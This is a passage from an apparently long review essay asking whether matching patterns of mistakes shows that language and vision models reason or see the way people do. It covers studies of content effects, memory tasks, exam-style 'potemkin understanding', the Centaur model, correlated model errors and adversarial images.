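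Details that should have made no difference greatly changed people's answers. When the thing on the table was coffee, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when it was stew. If readers assume that the writer mentioned the stove because it affected the food, "warmer" is a reasonable guess about what the writer meant. This assumption can't explain the difference by itself, because it should apply to coffee too. Across scenarios that varied only in such details, Gemma's answers had a correlation of 0.40 with people's.

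Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching, by which they mean responding to the whole familiar situation instead of applying an abstract rule. They looked for support in the models' attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of Ali, and others mainly to the relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads reduced the match with people much more than switching off the relation heads or randomly chosen heads.

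Switching off the content heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so these heads may matter for answering in general rather than specifically for answering as people do. The researchers could intervene only in the models, so the claim that people use a similar process still rests on the similarity between their answers and the models' answers.

### Believable conclusions and the wrong cards

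Psychologists have long known that people reason better about believable situations. For example, people often accept as logically valid the argument that all cats are mammals and some mammals are pets, so some cats are pets. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. People often reject the argument when "pets" is replaced with "dogs", which makes the conclusion false but leaves the logical form unchanged. Psychologists call this a content effect.

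Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and language models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The researchers wrote new problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Even among arguments of the same type, the models were more likely to fail on the ones people failed on. The models were also less confident about problems that took people longer.

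The resemblance was weaker on the Wason selection task. In the classic version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The correct choice is the D and the 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 could break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3, but the 3 can't break the rule whatever is on its other side.

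In the study, people and models had to choose exactly two cards, and both found the task hard. The models generally did better when the rule described a realistic situation, as did the people who took longest to answer. But when the models were wrong, they chose the equivalent of D and 3 less often than people did, and the equivalent of F with one of the numbers more often. Comparing only accuracy would have missed this difference. It is somewhat uncertain, because in some cases the models' errors looked more like people's when the researchers scored the probabilities another way.

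Content effects can also fade as models improve. The 2023 paper *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reported that the humanlike biases of earlier models had disappeared in ChatGPT. In 2024, however, Lampinen and colleagues still found content effects in several newer Gemini models.

### Forgetting different things

A transformer can access every word of its input, so one would expect it to be better than people at short-term memory tasks. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten such tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order. All nine models repeated 20 digits without error, and they were close to perfect on the other tasks.

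This left almost no natural mistakes to compare. The researchers wanted models that could stand in for human users, so they tried two ways of producing mistakes. In the first, they told the model to act like a person with limited memory. In the second, they made it store the material in four short notes and answer from the notes alone, because psychologists estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind.

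Both methods could bring models' scores closer to people's, but their wrong answers still differed from people's. When models acting as forgetful people got a string of digits wrong, 87% of their answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers. They typically repeated the whole string with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models that answered from notes often stopped early, for example giving only the first five of eight digits.

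The researchers also calculated how often a wrong digit was followed by another wrong digit. This happened 71% of the time for people, 56% for the models told to act forgetful, and 94% for the models that used notes. Neither method reproduced the human pattern, in which losing one digit often disrupts the ones after it but some people recover.

These results show that a model and a person can fail on the same trial without forgetting in the same way. The difference was between human forgetting and the models' imitation of it. The results are not evidence about how the models forget when they are not imitating people, because without that imitation the models hardly forgot anything on these tasks.

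### The same effect with different errors

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 psychological tasks to text, gave them to 54 downloadable models, and compared the models' answers with published human data. The models had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

One of the tasks was 2-back, in which a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each is the same as the letter two places earlier. In the sequence G, V, G, the last letter is a match. People are more likely to report a false match when a letter appeared recently but in the wrong position, and the models were too. This similarity doesn't show that the models confuse similar memories as people do, because they also reported matches for a third of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, and hardly distinguished true matches from recent letters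 in the wrong position.

The Stroop task gave a similar result. In the usual version, people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour while ignoring the word. In the text version, a label stated the ink colour. People's accuracy fell from 98% when the word and colour agreed to 93% when they conflicted, while the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%.

The table compares people with all 54 models and with the nine that had at least 27 billion parameters. All figures are percentages or differences in percentage points.

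| Measure | People | All models | Nine large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches on ordinary letters in 2-back | 7 | 33 | 42 |
| Extra Stroop errors when word and colour conflict | 5 | 37 | 9 |
| Responses to a "don't press" signal | 21 | 25 | 0 |
| Loss of accuracy when repeating digits backwards | 5 | 42 | 20 |

The larger models were much closer to people than the smaller ones on the Stroop task, but no closer on 2-back. On the "don't press" task, they never made the mistake that people made a fifth of the time, so performing better made them less like people. Hou and colleagues measured each model's distance from the human average on all 13 tasks and found that it did not consistently shrink as models got larger. The individual figures are uncertain because there were only nine large models; the excess of false matches on 2-back, for example, could be anywhere from 10 to 64 percentage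 points.

Nobody tested people on the text versions, so some of the differences may come from adapting the tasks to text. The models could still see earlier letters and word lists, and they had no time limit, but most had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Only the three models that reasoned first were better than people at telling true matches from misleading ones on 2-back. Some of the failures may therefore reflect trouble applying the instructions rather than anything like a memory limit.

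Hou and colleagues also asked models how confident they were in their answers to general-knowledge questions. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, but the probabilities the models gave to the two options did about as well as people's stated confidence. As with judgements of grammar, a model's probabilities can contain information missing from its answers.

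### Are the easy problems easy for both?

In CogBattery, people did worse at repeating nine digits forwards than at repeating three backwards, while the models showed the opposite pattern. People were correct 33% of the time on the first task and 96% on the second, compared with 75% and 61% for the models. If a person can repeat nine digits, we can safely assume that they can reverse three, but the same assumption would often fail for these models.

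Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied this problem in 32 models from three families, including GPT-4, released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. To put these on one difficulty scale, they asked people how likely an average person would be to fail, and matched the answers to simple features such as the number of carries in a sum. The scores therefore mostly reflect what people expect to be hard.

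Models did worse on problems that people expected to be harder, but they also failed on easy ones. Some could add numbers with more than 50 digits and still get 3913 + 92 wrong. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest problems. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

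A rank correlation would not detect these failures on easy problems, because it compares only the order of difficulty. A model can have the same ordering as people and still have no range of difficulty where its answers are reliable.

The later models also avoided questions less often. Earlier ones often produced text that obviously didn't answer the question, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers instead. Avoidance did not become much more common as problems got harder. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on problems they considered easy. Only easy sums and many of the anagrams were reasonably safe, because their answers are simple to check.

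The evidence on newer models is less systematic. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in models released in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score based on ten variations of each instruction. On one type of instruction, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the stricter one, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, dropped from 83% to 40%. That study varied the wording of instructions, and its results don't show whether the remaining failures were on problems people find easy.

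Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios provide a more direct test. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of them right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, well above people's 71%, and both matched people's pattern of difficulty less closely than weaker models did. They avoided many of the mistakes people made, which is a different kind of mismatch from the one Zhou and colleagues found. It is also less worrying for users, because a model that succeeds where people fail causes them no trouble. On Arthur's story items, R1 was also more accurate than people, but it still failed mostly on the items people found hard. A strong model can therefore find the same items hard as people do on one kind of problem but not on another.

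### What does passing a human exam show?

Examiners ask a few questions and infer that a candidate who answers them well understands the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and that it works for a model only if it misunderstands things in the same ways.

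For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose everyone who misunderstands haikus thinks the middle line has eight. Then one question about the middle line is enough to identify the people who understand them. But a model might correctly answer "seven" and then write haikus with middle lines of six, nine or ten syllables. The question would not detect this, because it only had to catch the mistake people make.

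The formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and the set of interpretations that people can have is F_h. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S that satisfies the following condition:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Any person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. Models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. If F_l contains an interpretation that is right on S and wrong elsewhere, a model can pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

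They state that the exam is valid for models if F_l and F_h are the same. It would also be valid under the weaker condition that people can have every misunderstanding a model can have. Only kinds of mistake that people don't make are a problem, so a model that never makes some of the human mistakes could still take the exam.

To look for such mistakes, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to judge whether an example fitted, produce an example, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. They failed at 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. When judging examples, the models were wrong about 28% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure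 rate of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. A person who misunderstood the scheme would be unlikely to give all three answers.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that people who can define a concept can use it. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier experiment by Lupyan in which people who could correctly explain the difference between odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which academic mathematicians, who know what "if" means in logic, solved fewer than half of the abstract Wason problems. Some failures to apply a correct definition are therefore normal for people. Such failures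 in models would be evidence of a non-humanlike misunderstanding only if they were more frequent than people's or different from them.

Definitions are also unusually easy for language models, because their training text contains many of them. Good exams ask candidates to apply concepts, and the models would have lost marks for failing to do so. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against treating a correct definition as proof of understanding, but weaker evidence against using whole exams to test it. All seven models are now old, so failure rates may be much lower for current ones.

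The argument doesn't depend on those rates. As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a model that scores 95% on a sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions drawn from the same source. But that score may not predict how well the model does on tasks the exam didn't include. A person who can answer hard questions can probably answer easier ones, so examiners can leave the easy ones out. The models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed on 3913 + 92 would have done well on such an exam. An exam for a model therefore needs some questions that would be unnecessary for a person, such as easy versions of the hard problems and the same problem with one irrelevant word changed.

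## Does a close match with human mistakes show a human-like strategy?

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) adapted Imagen, Google's text-to-image generator, to name the object in a picture and tested it on the model-vs-human benchmark. Although Imagen was not built to recognise objects, its mistakes matched people's more closely than those of any earlier model.

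Imagen is a diffusion model, trained to restore pictures covered in random noise with the help of text descriptions. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had Imagen restore it once for each of the 16 categories, using descriptions such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this with different amounts of noise and chose the category whose results were closest to the original. If the picture shows a dog, a description that mentions a dog should help Imagen more than one that mentions a clock.

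Imagen's κ with people was 0.31, the highest anyone had recorded on the benchmark. Its shape bias was 99%, compared with 96% for people. Using a famous drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, it produced a duck facing left when given the word "duck" and a rabbit facing right when given "rabbit", which is how people see them.

These results seemed to bear on an old theory of vision. In the 1860s, Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that the brain works out what could have caused the light reaching the eye, which requires some knowledge of how things look. An image generator contains such knowledge, while an ordinary classifier only needs to tell categories apart. Jaini and colleagues thought training with noise was a crucial factor, because noise might lead a model to ignore fine textures. But they noted that their models differed from ordinary classifiers in many ways besides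 being generators, and they did not claim that the brain works like Imagen.

Adding the same kind of noise to a ResNet-50's training and test pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%, but its κ with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. So noise could explain much of Imagen's shape bias, but not why its mistakes resembled people's.

### The effect of shrinking the pictures

Wolff, Klein and colleagues noted in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that every test picture given to Imagen had been shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a step that had attracted little attention. Jaini and colleagues did this because the part of Imagen they used works on pictures of that size. Image classifiers usually receive 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, much as blurring does.

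To measure how much this mattered, Wolff and colleagues tested an openly available version of CLIP, which is not a generator, and varied only the test pictures. The table compares the results with those of Imagen and two other generators that Jaini and colleagues had tested on larger pictures.

| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
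| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen, 64 × 64 | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion, 512 × 512 | 0.26 | 93% | 69% |
| Parti, 256 × 256 | 0.23 | 92% | 58% |

Just shrinking the pictures raised CLIP's κ above Imagen's, and blurring them closed more than half of CLIP's gap to the human-human ceiling. κ improved for every kind of distortion in the benchmark, and most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested improved too. Stronger blurring eventually lowered κ again.

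Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human level. Unequal accuracy limits κ, so the closer accuracy may explain part of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because Imagen and Stable Diffusion were also about as accurate as people but matched their mistakes less well.

The other two generators received much larger pictures than Imagen and still had a shape bias above 90%, so shrinking pictures to 64 pixels can't be the only way a generator gets a shape bias. (Stable Diffusion does compress pictures in a different way before processing them, which might also remove some texture.) But neither generator had a higher κ than CLIP had on the original pictures, so picture size explains the match with people's mistakes better than generative training does. Wolff and colleagues did not test Imagen itself on sharper pictures, which would have been the most direct check.

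### Is shared blur part of a shared strategy?

Blurring probably works because people did not see the test pictures sharply either. Contrast sensitivity, measured by the faintest stripes a person can detect, depends on how fine the stripes are and how long they are visible. The benchmark showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and people detect coarse stripes much better than fine ones when the exposure is that brief.

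Wolff and colleagues used a 1979 formula for contrast sensitivity to estimate how much detail people can see in that time. The blur that best matched the formula was about the same as the one that gave CLIP its highest κ. When they filtered the pictures with the formula, κ was 0.365. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the formula comes from experiments with striped patterns and contains no information about which objects people confuse. They also fitted a filter directly to the benchmark's human answers, which gave a κ of 0.38, but this is less convincing because they fitted and tested the filter on the same pictures.

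If a strategy is the whole procedure from input to answer, blurred CLIP arguably has a more human-like one. The eye and the early stages of the visual system lose fine detail before a person recognises anything, so a model that keeps this detail can use information that people don't have.

But two systems can receive the same poor input and process it differently. Suppose two pupils copy 52 − 38 from a smudged blackboard and both read it as 52 − 33. One borrows, the other counts up from 33, and both write 19. Their shared mistake is evidence that they read the same digits, but not that they subtract in the same way. Similarly, CLIP's κ rose by 0.09 when the pictures were blurred, although nothing inside the model had changed. The blur also partly reflects how briefly the experiment showed the pictures, since people would have seen more detail if they had stayed on the screen longer.

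It seems best to count the blur as one shared stage. The higher κ then supports the claim that people and the model rely on similar coarse information in these pictures, but it gives little evidence of how either gets from that information to the word "dog".

### Hard questions and human text

Some items are hard for almost any system, whatever its strategy. The studies of ImageNet found that ambiguous photographs and wrong answer keys both produce shared failures. All 37 language models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) got the same 160 questions wrong on *MMLU-Pro*, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options for each question, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to, on some questions, 100%. A mistake in the answer key or an unusually tempting wrong option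 would produce such strong agreement.

Language models can also pick up human mistakes from their training text. This can't explain every match, because Linzen and Leonard's networks made attraction errors after training on text without such mistakes.

In their study of everyday reasoning, Studdiford and Lupyan checked a related possibility, that people and models might both prefer whichever answer makes a more familiar string of words. When they controlled for how common each three-word sequence was and the probability GPT-2 assigned to the text, the link between people's and models' accuracy hardly weakened. Familiar wording is therefore an unlikely explanation. This doesn't rule out that the models learned mistaken ideas from text, because people can express the same idea in many different words.

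### Training a model on people's choices

A match can also come from fitting a system to human answers, and in the extreme case this requires no strategy. Wolff and colleagues calculated which list of right and wrong results would agree best with the people in the model-vs-human benchmark. The list's agreement with them (κ) is 0.674, compared with 0.43 between people, because it can match the majority result on each picture, while individual people have occasional lapses that others don't share.

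Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict human choices in psychological experiments. They called the result Centaur. For training, they collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote the experiments as text. One experiment, for example, became a description of two slot machines followed by a record of which machine a participant chose each time and how many points they won.

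When tested on people whose data was left out of its training, Centaur gave the choices they made an average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the specific experiments. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the log-likelihoods in the paper.) Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Llama without the extra training reached 56%, so training on ordinary text was enough for it to predict people's choices almost as well as the specialised models did.

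Centaur also predicted people's choices in tasks outside its training data: a familiar task with a new story, a task with three slot machines when the closest training examples had two, and a test of logical reasoning. In a few experiments, the researchers let Centaur make a whole series of choices by itself, adding each choice to the text before the next one. On one slot-machine task, it averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

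Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of how people think. Critics doubt that predicting choices so well says much about thinking. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, tested Centaur with damaged instructions on the four tasks for which it fitted people best:

- With the instructions removed but the record of the task left in, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks.
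- With a false instruction always to answer "J", it again did better on all four.
- With everything removed except the choices themselves, it did better on two of the four.

The last result is the most damaging because Centaur had no information about what people were choosing between, so it must have relied on patterns in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. The false instruction is a less convincing test. A person who received it would presumably press J, but the text that followed showed a participant who kept pressing other keys, so a good predictor should expect that participant to keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur's predictions also became worse in all three conditions, so it had been using the missing information to some extent.

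Other critics object to the whole approach. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind, and that simple changes to an experiment expose this by making it behave implausibly. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data that didn't come from people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games much better than those of an artificial player (64% against 35%), but that result only shows that Centaur learned about people from data about people, which the critics don't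 deny.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares Centaur to someone who reads the beginning of a story about an experiment and guesses how it continues, rather than to a participant in the experiment. The comparison is helpful because predicting a mistake is different from making it. A teacher who knows that a pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger can predict that he will write 26 for 52 − 38, but she doesn't subtract that way herself. She does need to know his rule to predict his answers to new problems. Centaur's success on unfamiliar tasks may likewise mean that it has learned something true about how people choose. Researchers would still have to extract that knowledge before it could explain anything, and having it would not make Centaur's own procedure human-like.

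### Models that share mistakes with one another

Many language models match people's mistakes to some degree, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to treat each match as separate confirmation of a human-like strategy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards, using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

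| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Tempting wrong options probably account for some of the excess, but the models' origins mattered too. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same basic architecture agreed about 8 points more often. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

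More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, when two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. This may be because the few questions good models still miss include a larger share of faulty or misleading ones, or because the companies train their models on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

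If 46 language models all match people on a set of problems, as in Studdiford and Lupyan's study, this is much weaker evidence of a human-like strategy than 46 independent matches would be. A single cause, such as the training text the models share, could have produced all the matches.

### How much does a match change the odds?

Like Geirhos and colleagues, Guest and Martin (2023) point out in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that a match doesn't imply a shared strategy, even though a shared strategy implies a match. Treating the match as proof is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the right time, but studying the chip would teach us nothing about the gears.

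They also think researchers apply their rule selectively. Researchers take a model's match with people as a sign that it works as people do. But when tiny pixel changes make the same model mistake a panda for a gibbon, researchers usually conclude that the model needs adjusting, not that it was the wrong kind of model.

As a point about logic, the objection is correct. But scientists rarely have proof of this kind, and a match can still make a shared strategy more likely. How much more likely depends on how often a match would occur without one:

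odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match with a shared strategy / chance of a match without one)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose we initially give a model a 50% chance of sharing people's strategy, or odds of 1 to 1. If it does share their strategy, we expect its mistakes to match theirs closely 90% of the time. If it doesn't, we still expect a close match 40% of the time, because some items are hard for everyone. After a close match, the odds that the model shares people's strategy are 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%.

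Now suppose we choose items of equal difficulty, so hard items can no longer produce a match by themselves. The chance of a match without a shared strategy falls from 40% to 10%, and the same match now gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, that the strategy is shared. If we had started with a probability of only 10%, the match would have raised it to 20% without controlling for difficulty and to 50% with that control.

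Severe testing has a similar basis. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an argument by Bowers and colleagues that the evidence for human-like object recognition in neural networks is remarkably weak by this standard. Imagen illustrates this. In 2023, its κ of 0.31 looked hard to achieve without generative training. An ordinary classifier then reached 0.37 on blurred pictures, which showed that a match like Imagen's was quite likely without generative training. Imagen's match was therefore hardly evidence for generative training.

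Guest and Martin anticipate this kind of reply. They argue that probabilistic reasoning has the same problem if its premises are wrong, and that choosing the best explanation only works when there are good explanations to choose from. This is a serious difficulty for the calculation because "without a shared strategy" covers every other way of producing a match, including ways nobody has thought of. A researcher who did the calculation in 2023 could easily have left out the size of the pictures, and would then have been too confident.

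Researchers can estimate the 40% figure rather than guess it, by giving the same items to systems that they know work differently from people and seeing how often those systems match people equally well. For the estimate to be informative, the systems must also differ from one another, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that language models from different companies may not differ enough.

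## Does a mismatch with human mistakes show a shortcut?

A pupil can work out 52 − 38 by counting up from 38. She adds 2 to reach 40 and another 12 to reach 52, so the answer is 14. Because she never borrows, she makes no borrowing errors, and her wrong answers will differ from those of classmates who borrow. But her strategy isn't a shortcut, because counting up works for any subtraction.

A mismatch in errors is not enough to show that a model uses a shortcut. The mismatch also has to come from a difference in strategy, and the model's strategy has to fail when an incidental regularity is removed. Researchers disagree about how easy it is to establish either condition.

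### The case for different strategies

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, dispute the common claim that neural networks are the best models of biological vision. They argue that networks often rival human accuracy with strategies very different from people's. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, add that this difference is growing as networks become larger and more accurate. In the 2026 results on silhouettes, by contrast, more accurate models agreed with people somewhat more, though most models still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

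Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, base their case on many kinds of mismatch and combine them in a thought experiment. They imagine one set of pictures that includes objects seen from slightly unusual angles and adversarial images, which are altered or generated to make a network give a wrong answer. People would do about as well as usual on this set, but the networks' accuracy could fall to zero. A second set contains distorted pictures on which people reliably fail and networks do well. They argue that nobody could construct both sets if people and networks recognised objects in similar ways.

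Using two sets makes the argument stronger, because a network that used the same strategy as people but had a poorer picture to work from should do worse on both sets.

Wichmann and Geirhos concluded that networks were promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. They called this verdict a snapshot and expected networks to improve.

### Performance and competence

People and networks can have different limits, which could also produce two such sets. People might fail on one set because their eyes miss fine detail, and networks might fail on the other because they have a restricted list of answers, even if the processing between input and answer were the same in both.

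Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, makes this objection using a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in experiments, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

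A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked linguistic competence.

Firestone recommends three ways of making comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Blurring CLIP's test pictures did this, and brought its mistakes closer to people's.
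- Give people the machine's limits, such as a short look at the picture or a fixed list of answers.
- Adapt the task to each. In one study, people recognised objects from ever smaller patches until they suddenly failed, while networks got worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When others chose patches by testing networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

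The objection would be too convenient if researchers could explain away any mismatch by imagining a hidden limit. Firestone instead names limits that experimenters can test, and describes a mismatch that he thinks those limits can't explain. In 2018, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network had not learned after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks had the same two possible answers.

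Even this doesn't show a shortcut, because these networks never scored well in the first place.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Some of the strangest mismatches come from adversarial images, such as meaningless patterns that a network confidently identifies as a bagel or a pinwheel. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) suspected that the list of permitted answers was partly responsible. AlexNet, the network in their main experiments, had to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. It could not answer "yellow blob", or distinguish something that merely resembles a bagel from something that appears to be a real one.

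They showed people 48 of these patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern, and asked which one the machine had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, people saw all 48 labels at once, and 88% of participants matched AlexNet more often than chance. The result was similar when the instructions didn't mention a machine and just asked what the picture was.

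In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out that the 88% is the share of people who beat chance, not the share of answers that matched. Someone who matched AlexNet on two of the 48 patterns counted as beating chance. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded people would have counted too. The average person matched AlexNet on 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing.

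The researchers then made the wrong options more tempting. For an orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", for example, people chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The table shows how often people chose the network's label for ten such patterns. Random guessing would match it 25% of the time.

| Other three labels | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Random | 49.8% |
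| Chosen to fit the pattern's colour or shape | 28.5% |

The two studies are fairly consistent. People notice some of the features that the network responds to, such as an orange curve, so forced choice partly explains why its answers look absurd. But to people an orange curve fits many objects, while the network was more than 99% confident in "volcano" even with all the other labels available. The list of answers can't explain that difference. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new patterns that looked like television static, and people matched the networks' labels for these no better than chance.

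The limits of human eyesight could explain why people don't share a network's mistakes on some other adversarial images, such as the panda that a network mistakes for a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone note that the changes in such images can be too small to alter a single pixel on a monitor, so people's failure to notice them reveals little about how they recognise animals. Firestone describes an experiment in which the changes had to fool networks that received pictures through a model of the human retina. The altered cats looked somewhat like dogs to people too, at least when the pictures appeared briefly. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) likewise reports that subtle changes designed to confuse computers can affect human perception.

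These effects are much weaker than those in networks. Wichmann and Geirhos note that the retina experiment used only similar categories, such as cats and dogs, and conditions in which people already made many mistakes. They predict that changing each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% will never make people see a crocodile, though it is enough to fool a standard ResNet-50. Dujmović and colleagues add that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, even though people can easily see these changes.

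### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested how pose and viewing time affect object recognition. They made pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, without backgrounds, and offered two possible names for each. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further processing. Everyone then repeated the task without a time limit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 50%.

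| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

People lost almost all of their advantage over the image classifiers on rotated objects when they saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds. If viewing time had been the only important difference, they should also have failed on the same pictures as the classifiers.

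People apparently did not struggle with the same rotated pictures as the classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues had used another network, EfficientNet, to choose 51 pictures that it recognised and 45 that it did not. The five classifiers averaged 80% on the first set and 54% on the second. People did about equally well on both, with or without a time limit. They made too few errors to compare without a limit, but many at 40 milliseconds. The twelve people in that group completed 384 trials with rotated objects, so a gap as wide as the classifiers' would have been easy to see.

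Ollikka and colleagues calculated κ only for the 40-millisecond group, so we don't know how it changed with exposure time. The classifiers agreed with one another significantly more than they agreed with people. Unequal accuracy can't explain this, because the accuracies were similar, but guessing might. If people either recognise an object or guess between the two names, a score of 69.8% means that they recognised about 40% of the objects and guessed on the rest. Those guesses would lower a person's κ with anyone, including other people. The comparison based on EfficientNet's failures is better evidence because it averages over many guesses.

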